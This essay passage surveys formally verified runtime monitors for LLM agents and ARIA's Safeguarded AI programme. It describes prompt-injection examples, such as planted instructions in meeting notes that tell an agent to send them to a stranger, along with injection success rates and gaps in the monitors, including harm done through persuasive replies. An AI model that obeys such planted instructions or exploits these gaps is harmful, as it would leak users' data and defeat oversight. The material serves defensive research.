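Software suits this approach because much of the model already exists. The program can directly observe which function the agent called and which address it entered, and it can record what the agent read before it acted. The permissions are entries in a database. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as a black box that may attempt anything. Under the paper's guarantee, no action that the policy forbids ever happens, provided that the monitor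 intercepts every action the policy covers before it takes effect and receives accurate facts about that action and its history.

Such a small model leaves out the meaning of what the agent writes, how people react to it, and anything that happens beyond the interface. It can record that an email went to a supplier, but not that the supplier believed a false statement in it and shipped the goods to the wrong place.

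Much of this work is a response to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a document or web page it will read. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models tested sometimes obeyed such instructions, with attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

### A rule about recipients

Suppose an agent may send files only to recipients the user named. Let $N$ be the set of addresses the user has entered or picked from a contact list. For a call that sends file $f$ to recipient $r$, the policy is

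$$\text{permitted}(\text{send}(f, r)) \iff r \in N.$$

The user picks Anna's address and asks the agent to send her the meeting notes. The check then works as follows:

1. The monitor adds Anna's address to $N$. Nothing in a file, on a web page or in the agent's own output can add an address.
2. The agent opens the notes, which contain a planted instruction to send them to a stranger.
3. If the agent proposes that call, the monitor looks for the stranger's address in $N$, doesn't find it, and blocks the call.
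4. If the agent proposes to send the notes to Anna, the monitor permits it.

The monitor does not have to recognise the planted text as an attack. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that seven of nine attack goals in a banking benchmark depended on whether the user had named the target of the action.

If the agent attaches the company's salary list instead of the notes, the call still satisfies the policy because Anna is in $N$, and she receives everyone's salary. The company could also require the user to name the file, but the agent might still have written a wrong deadline into the notes.

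Yu and colleagues measured a similar gap in their rule, which allowed payments only to payees the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 attacked runs, but in eight of them the agent sent an injected payment to a payee from the history. The rule also blocked a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill the user had asked the agent to pay.

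### Rules that check each call

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing such policies. Each rule names a trigger, a list of checks and a response. If the trigger occurs and all the checks are true, the response runs before the agent's action. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or make the language model reconsider.

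This assumes that AgentSpec detects every relevant action and that its checks, which are ordinary program code, are correct. Some checks contain a small world model. For example, one rule is meant to stop a household robot from pouring water onto a laptop. It uses a list of objects the robot may pour water on, such as houseplants, so it can fail if the list is wrong.

In the tests, the robot stopped carrying out hazardous instructions in all ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. AgentSpec also intercepted more than 90% of risky programs written by a coding agent. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks. The results therefore show that the language can express the rules, but not how well someone would anticipate the risks without those descriptions.

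More general rules need more information than agent logs usually contain. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs against five rules in temporal logic, such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on one benchmark, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the deletion rule in effect prohibited every deletion. A more expressive logic can't fix this, because it can't supply information missing from the recordings.

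### Policies compiled to code and verified before use

VeriGuard has a language model write the policy as a Python function, together with a contract that the function must meet. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe how it first resolves ambiguities in the user's request, then tests the function, and finally passes it to a program verifier. The verifier tries to prove

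$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\ p\ \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before the function $p$ runs, then $C_{\text{post}}$ holds afterwards. For the rule about recipients, $C_{\text{post}}$ could state that the function returns "allow" only if $r$ is in $N$. If the proof fails, the model revises the code or the contract and tries again.

The proof covers only the function. During operation, another language model reads the agent's data and fills in $r$ and $N$. If it gets either wrong, the function can work as proved and still return "allow" for a call the user never wanted. Someone also has to check that the contract expresses what the user meant.

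With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate from 51.9% to zero and raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 42.1% to 63.3%. A language model that judged whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. VeriGuard seems to have reached zero before the researchers added the verification step. The experiment is therefore good evidence that VeriGuard can stop attacks while letting the agent complete more of its tasks, but weak evidence that the proofs added any safety.

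Simpler checks can catch many faulty rules. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from the written policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Their compiler compares each rule with the list of tools and the arguments they accept, without a theorem prover. It repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13.2% of those for a shop. With the remaining rules in force, the share of the airline agent's state-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and task success did not fall. These checks find rules that cannot work, but they don't detect a working rule that expresses the wrong policy.

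### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, a *privileged* language model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A *quarantined* model, which cannot call tools, extracts information from untrusted text. A planted instruction can therefore change a value the plan uses, such as an address, but can't add a step.

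To protect the values too, the program that runs the plan attaches tags to each one, recording where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tags. This could have stopped the salary list from reaching Anna:

$$\text{permitted}(\text{send}(f, r)) \iff r \in N \ \wedge\ r \in \text{readers}(f).$$

The design assumes that the user's request and some of the tools are trustworthy, that the tags are right, and that the program handling them has no relevant bugs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) addresses the last assumption with a formally verified interpreter for such agents.

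CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan starts. Suppose the plan reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends Bob a message. A model checker explores every path through the plan and tests whether

$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{call\_send} \Rightarrow \text{recipient\_trusted}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path". Bob's address came from untrusted text, so the plan fails before the agent has done anything. The model checker returns the offending path, and the planner can use it to write a better plan.

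Tracking is very effective against injections, but it reduces task success more than the other approaches do. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation reported no successful attacks for some models, while task success fell by between 3 and 32 percentage points, depending on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The loss was still large in August 2026, when *SPA* (2026) reported that tracking stopped all 949 attacks but cut task success from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the lost tasks required using a value from an untrusted source in a sensitive call, as paying a bill does.

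Labels also spread, because once an agent has read something sensitive, a cautious tracker has to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as sensitive. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this *label creep* in groups of agents that pass information to each other. It was less severe when the agents could communicate directly and when only a few of them handled sensitive tools, but no arrangement prevented it entirely. They conclude that such systems also need rules for removing labels safely, but each rule would add an assumption that somebody has to justify.

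A more selective policy can recover some of the lost usefulness. One of Palumbo and colleagues' policies blocks an email only if it goes to an outsider and depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. In a test with five trials, it stopped every attempt to leak a secret file and let every harmless email through. They tested a different policy, also based on where data came from, on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, travel and banking tasks with prompt injections. Adding this policy to a prompt that repeats the user's request reduced attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%. With both, agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 33.2% under an information-flow control policy and 83.7% with the prompt alone.

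*APPA* (2026) leaves out the AgentDojo benchmark because frontier models now resist its injections without any defence. On a newer benchmark, APPA's tracking system, which helps agents recover after a blocked call, stopped all 720 attacks, and agents using it completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of the tasks. Control versions completed at least 90% of the tasks, but at least 30% of the attacks on them succeeded.

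### Verified policies in late 2026

All of these designs work best when the agent has a fixed list of tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents combine tools freely and visit arbitrary web addresses, so they have no fixed list of possible actions. A coding agent is the extreme case, because a single command can start a script that does almost anything.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It tracks which files the command reads, writes or tries to upload, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits all of them. For example, Tether lets an agent upload a harmless report, but blocks the same upload command after the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report, because the report has inherited the inventory's label.

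The researchers proved seven properties of their policy in Lean for action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never reaches an outside host. The proofs depend on Tether correctly working out from the operating system's records what each command did, which the researchers tested but did not prove. When Tether can't determine whether data moved from one file to another, it treats the data as having moved.

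In a test on recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. A language-model monitor caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. But the test left out runs with background processes or databases, which Tether doesn't yet model in detail. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. For example, an agent can write a malicious change into a file it is allowed to edit without breaking any rule about files. Because the runs were recorded, the test also can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked.

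The most careful evaluation so far lets the agents respond. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for three customer-service domains of τ²-bench, with 45 rules for 43 tools. Their monitor allows a call only if some permission covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no necessary fact is missing. They proved in Lean that the monitor's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules. Like Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee, theirs requires that every consequential call pass through the monitor and that the monitor receive accurate facts.

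They ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks with and without the monitor, and measured obedience to the policy separately from success at the task. They also tested the models on DTap, a benchmark of prompt injections:

| Measure | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: forbidden calls carried out | at least 33 | 0 |
| Customer service: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
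| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The small loss in task success in customer service is not statistically significant. Keeping it small depends on the monitor's feedback about which rule the agent broke and how it might comply. When the monitor refused actions without this feedback, task success fell significantly, to 68.9%.

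The loss on DTap was large because the agents had permission to read but not to change anything, so every task that required a change failed. This restriction also partly explains the low attack rates there. The telecoms domain gives the fairest comparison because its ordinary tasks rarely need changes. In that domain, direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and task success stayed at about 75%.

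The proof also can't show that the 45 rules capture the companies' written policies. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Another language model, acting as a judge, found breaches of the written policy in 6.5% of the guarded runs and 9.7% of the unguarded ones. An audit showed that some of these were the judge's mistakes, while others involved requirements nobody had formalised. The proof doesn't depend on the model, but the effect on task success may differ for frontier models, because the agents tested were small models from a single family and the customers were simulated.

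### When the harm is in the words

LeanGuard checks tool calls but not what the agent tells people. In customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the reply itself succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard and 41.0% of runs without it. In the medical domain, such attacks included manipulated diagnoses and advice that ignored a patient's allergies.

These results support both sides of the dispute between Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds over closed domains. Ammann expects GS AI to become broadly useful because people can build many narrow applications with the same methods. Customer-service agents are a good example of such an application, as long as the danger is a wrongful refund or a deleted account. But most of these agents work by talking to people, and none of these systems has a specification that prohibits an AI from exploiting human psychology.

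A policy on tool calls can be exact because a call has the same form whoever receives it. Messages to people are harder to check. "Your flight is cancelled" is helpful if true and harmful if false, and even a true statement can mislead someone who lacks the context. Designers can make messages partly checkable by restricting what the agent may write. For example, a booking agent could choose among fixed messages and fill in the times from the airline's database, so that a monitor could verify every word. This would work for booking confirmations but not for advice, negotiation or teaching, which are valuable because the agent can say things nobody wrote in advance.

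Ammann replies that GS AI is meant for systems too dangerous to talk to directly, so people would receive only checked solutions to well-defined problems. This is coherent, but it avoids the risk of persuasion by not letting people converse with the system.

Persuasion also matters for the policies that do work, because many of them end in a request for human approval, as AgentSpec's rule for money transfers does. LeanGuard can prove that a valid confirmation exists and that the agent hasn't used it before, but the proof doesn't cover how a conversation becomes a record of consent or whether the customer understood the request. If the agent can talk the customer into agreeing, the customer's judgement is part of the trusted base. For actions that could do serious harm, approval would be safer coming from someone the agent can't talk to, who sees the exact action rather than the agent's account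 of it.

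## Have partial guarantees helped the larger programme?

The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to demonstrate guaranteed-safe AI as a whole, with a powerful AI system, a world model, a specification and a proof working together in a real industry. Two years later, ARIA had cancelled a large part of that plan and was funding teams to verify security software. The £59 million programme is a useful case for judging how much partial guarantees help a larger project, because its directors had to decide which parts to keep when they gave up the original approach.

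### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, built the plan around a *gatekeeper*, a safeguard that lets an AI system act only within limits that people have agreed for a particular application. Frontier models would do much of the work:

1. Adapted models help experts write a mathematical model of the part of the world that matters for the task, and state the safety specification in its terms.
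2. Other models search for a proof that limits the probability of a violation. A small, verified checker then examines the proof.
3. A training process turns a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify.

The programme had three areas. Each was meant to refute a claim that Dalrymple expected from sceptics:

| Area | Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A modelling language that experts on power grids or epidemics can use without being mathematicians |
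| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets such a specification could not compete | A controller with proved bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation that keeps such a system in everyday operation |

The programme's plan allowed for partial success from the start. Dalrymple wrote that success in any one of its three areas would make the programme valuable, and that success in all three would show a workable path to safe transformative AI.

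The programme also had a political aim. Dalrymple hoped that rival powers would agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers if the research was quick enough and the restricted systems earned enough in the meantime. In a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple assumed that people expected the research to take 30 years and the restricted systems to earn 3% of what unconstrained AI would. A successful programme might change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. Each player could then rationally cooperate, provided the others did too. These figures are assumptions, but they show how much the plan depended on persuading people outside it.

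### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had intended to give £18 million, about 30% of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation that would do all the machine-learning research. Applications closed on 1 October 2025, but ARIA stopped the selection. Dalrymple gives the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Dalrymple thought ordinary models would probably soon have many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop, so the selection would most likely have ended without a winner.

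This forecast has held up well for proofs. Within a year, AI agents had helped verify the xv6 kernel and Claude had proved security properties of 123 libraries, both without ARIA's machine-learning team. The forecast is still untested for the rest of the cancelled work. A model that writes excellent proofs about software can't necessarily produce a neural controller for a power grid that is both provably safe and better than its rivals.

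The applications area changed next. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams had begun work on it in April 2025. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, let these projects run to their planned end, but the programme dropped the second round of funding for physical applications. The reason given was that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only the people who use AI through it, so anyone planning an attack will use an equally capable system through an ordinary chat interface if one is available.

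In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains the new direction by saying that frontier AI has progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million went to the tools, and the applications area turned to cybersecurity. The aim now is to make society more resilient to whatever AI other people deploy. No proof about a gatekeeper could have prevented this change, because the original plan relied on choices by companies and governments that the proof would not have covered.

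### What carried over

| Part of the 2024 plan | Its place in the plan of May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Modelling and specification languages | Kept, and extended to software and hardware |
| Proof infrastructure | Kept, and redesigned for many AI agents working in parallel |
| Certificates for neural controllers | Kept as part of the research on tools |
| Runtime monitors and backup controllers | Kept, mainly for later physical applications |
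| A dedicated machine-learning organisation | Cancelled |
| Demonstrations in physical systems | Postponed, apart from the projects already under way |
| Agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | No longer the focus |

The parts that Ammann kept have uses outside a gatekeeper. For example, the programme is designing a database that stores models, specifications and proofs together. It could reject any change without the necessary proof, and recheck only what the change affects. That would help a team maintaining a verified kernel as much as one modelling a power grid.

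Cancelling the machine-learning area left a gap in the original argument. The tools are still a response to the claim that nobody can specify safety formally, and a widely used security component would be some evidence that people adopt verified systems. But the programme no longer has a dedicated effort to show that an AI controller with proved bounds can outperform one without them, and even a very successful firewall would give a grid operator little evidence of that.

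### Results up to December 2026

The programme has so far produced mostly theory. Ammann's programme has supported 22 projects on the mathematics of world models, specifications and certificates. Capucci and Myers's method for combining Lyapunov functions came from this group of researchers.

The SAILS project, one of the physical applications, studies how AI could improve the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses for guaranteed-safe AI. It is now working with companies to build and test these applications. The interviews are useful evidence of what customers need, but not of whether a guarantee would hold in a real supply chain.

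In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. Many power grids, water systems and air traffic control systems now send commands over the internet instead of dedicated wires. A verified firewall would secure the connection between two points in such a system. ARIA does not appear to have announced a finished one by early December 2026.

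The cybersecurity projects are too recent to provide much evidence. In May 2026, Ammann opened a £20 million call for "Blue Teams" that build and verify security software, and for an independent "Red Team" that attacks it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. If the teams started on 1 September as planned, they would have completed only one full cycle by early December.

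Ammann's programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is still looking for more teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October 2026 as the deadline for the next batch of proposals, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million available for each team.

One example target in the call, similar to Dalrymple's firewall, is a program that manages a private network built with WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted connections. The program decides which devices may find and reach which others. The proof would have to show that only authorised devices can ever do so, even when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. For instance, a laptop that lost its access in the morning must not be able to connect in the afternoon with its old settings.

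The partial result that has influenced the programme most so far came from a separate project, HACMS. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, and Kathleen Fisher, who led it, now runs ARIA. When the gatekeeper plan ran into trouble, its directors could turn to verified software, which had already worked on a helicopter.

### The case for partial results

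A component can protect people long before the system it was meant for is complete. Ammann's call favours components that operators can add to old equipment, because a water company can't easily replace pumps that have to run all day. A verified gateway in front of the pumps would be useful even if nobody built a gatekeeper for AI.

Partial results also help researchers find their mistakes sooner. In 2024, after comments on the first version of the thesis, Dalrymple moved the first call for applications from last place to second, so that future users could influence the tools while researchers were still designing them. Faster feedback was also one of Dalrymple's reasons for turning to software. A Red Team can attack a new gateway within weeks, whereas a claim about rare failures of a power grid might take decades to test.

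Other people can reuse the tools because work on them is open source or permissively licensed by default. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on the programme's examples. A proof checker gives a model feedback that is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a program can pass the tests and still fail on other inputs. Models trained this way should be better at using the tools. This depends on the specifications, since a model can also learn to prove easy statements that aren't useful.

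Finally, a working example may change what engineers and regulators ask for. A regulator is unlikely to require machine-checked proofs from companies if nobody has produced them for a real product. But a regulator also needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system the company actually runs before using it to support a decision. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, along with how to provide such evidence without revealing trade secrets.

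### Does success with software transfer?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as an approach to AI safety, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. On this view, verifying a hundred programs would provide little evidence about a machine that synthesises DNA. A program's instructions have exact definitions, while nobody has written down everything a new protein might do in a human body.

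Omohundro, who proposed the "provably compliant" hardware with Tegmark, replies that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This is a good answer for a firewall or a chip, but a much weaker one for a human body, a market or an electorate, because people didn't design those to be verifiable and can't replace them with simpler versions.

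The transfer can fail even within software. We can prove that a program never corrupts its own memory, but it is far harder to prove that it will never crash someone else's database, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered bug. That proof would need a model of the database, including the bug. Proving that a component resists attack therefore doesn't establish that an AI system's actions are harmless, which is what the gatekeeper was meant to prove.

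Hatfield-Dodds calls guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration project instead of more papers. A verified firewall would meet only part of this demand. Hatfield-Dodds already supports using formal tools in addition to current practice. The dispute is about whether anyone can build a model of an open environment that is both sound and useful, and a firewall doesn't need one. A certified system for managing a hospital's medicine supply would be better evidence, because its model would have to cover late deliveries and sudden epidemics.

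### False confidence and drift

A verified component can make people less careful with the rest of the system. Suppose a water company has ten pumps connected to the internet, each with a 2% chance of a break-in per year, so it can expect 0.2 break-ins a year. A verified firewall halves the risk for each pump to 1%. The managers feel reassured and connect 20 more pumps, which had been safe from remote attack because they were offline. The company can now expect 0.3 break-ins a year, although the firewall does exactly what its proof guarantees.

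Ammann's call acknowledges these limits, warning that a specification may be incomplete, that real attacks may fall outside the threat model, and that assumptions may fail in use. It also rejects proposals with vague or inflated claims. The call focuses on what it terms "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a system, and estimates that they account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Other attacks rely on methods such as deceiving employees or compromising suppliers, and some attackers would probably switch to those methods if purely technical attacks stopped working.

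The Red Team could create false confidence. It has one week for each attack and will work with several Blue Teams at once, whereas the HACMS attackers had six weeks. But it can watch the Blue Teams while they build, and AI has made searching for faults much faster. The agent that tested lean-zip found both of its faults in less than a day. A failed one-week attack is therefore better evidence of security now than it would have been in 2017, but it is still weak evidence that a system would withstand an enemy who has a year.

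A more serious objection to the programme as a whole is that its aim has drifted. The 2024 plan was meant to control what a powerful AI system does. The new plan uses AI to strengthen the things such a system might attack, without changing the system itself. This would make it harder for an AI to break into a power station, but it might not stop one that persuades an operator to open the gates or already has legitimate access.

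### Ammann's replies

The main replies to these critics, which Ammann wrote before the programme changed course, fit the new plan better than the old one. Ammann does not present guaranteed-safe AI as a solution to every AI risk. Securing critical software would be a major achievement even if the methods never worked anywhere else, because it would limit the damage that a criminal or a rogue AI could do while people work on the remaining problems.

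Ammann also argues that verification, unlike ordinary bug-finding, favours defenders. An AI that finds bugs is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, but a proof that a whole class of bugs is absent benefits only the defender. This is largely right for the verified code, but not for the assumptions the proof relies on.

The broadest reply comes from Ammann, who argues that AI safety needs an "anytime" portfolio of research. Nobody knows when dangerous AI systems will arrive, so the portfolio should offer the best feasible protection at each stage. The term comes from computer science, where an anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever a user interrupts it, and a better answer the longer it runs.

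A simple calculation shows the strength of this argument. Suppose a project has three stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and must stop at the first failure. If only the finished system has any value, say 100 units, the project's expected value is

$$0.5^3 \times 100 = 12.5.$$

Now suppose the first two stages each produce something worth 10 units, and the last adds the remaining 80. The expected value is

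$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5^2 \times 10 + 0.5^3 \times 80 = 17.5.$$

The finished system has the same value in both cases, but the staged project's expected value is 40% higher because the project keeps some value if it ends early. However, if making the early results useful distracts the researchers and lowers each stage's chance of success to 40%, the staged project's expected value falls to about 10.7, which is less than that of the all-or-nothing project.

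The argument therefore supports partial results that are on or near the path to the larger goal. Research on modelling languages and certificates seems to qualify, because any later gatekeeper would need both. A verified firewall qualifies mainly because building it produces tools and experience. The portfolio argument doesn't determine how much of a safety budget should go to formal methods, which depends on what other approaches could achieve with the same money.

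### Rules for a project that may not reach its goal

A team should publish its assumptions with every proof. Users of seL4 could tell at once that its proof didn't cover Meltdown, but users of WPA2 had no such warning about reinstalled keys. The proof for the WireGuard manager would assume that the office issuing device identities does so correctly. If an attacker tricks that office into registering a laptop, the program will let the laptop in and still meet its specification. The company needs to know this so that it can protect the office too.

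Ammann's call requires teams to publish all specifications and proofs but lets them keep ownership of the software. This is a reasonable compromise if it encourages companies to adopt the results. If the software stays secret, however, outsiders can check the proof but cannot confirm that it describes the running program. The team should then also provide independent evidence that it does.

Before choosing a component, planners can ask whether they would still want it if all other funding stopped. ARIA faced this situation in November 2025, and the tools were still worth having because people could use them without a gatekeeper. Applicants to the call are asked for a "tractability ladder", a series of targets that are each valuable separately. For SSH, the protocol for remote login, the ladder starts with reading incoming messages safely and checking who the user is, then moves to the code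 that runs several sessions over one connection, and ends with a complete server that can replace existing ones. Each step should also work with existing software, a test that caught the swapped key fields in *The Prover Is the Judge*.

Models should be easy to extend, because somebody will eventually find something missing from them, and the old proof won't cover the addition. Engineers may have to redo the whole proof if the model is one large block, but if it consists of components with contracts, they need new proofs only where the addition changes a component or breaks one of its assumptions. Granite's branch predictor was quick to add because the specification could stay the same, while the new model of WPA2 took far more work.

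Finally, a project should measure the failures that its model does not cover. Fonseca and colleagues sorted the bugs they found by origin, which showed developers where to test next, as a count of proved theorems could not have done. ARIA's Red Team could keep the same kind of record for every cycle, and attack an unverified version of each component for comparison, as the HACMS attackers did with the original vehicles. Once a firewall is in use, its operators should also count the break-ins that go around it, for example with a stolen password. Otherwise, a fall in attacks through the firewall could look like success even if total break-ins rose.
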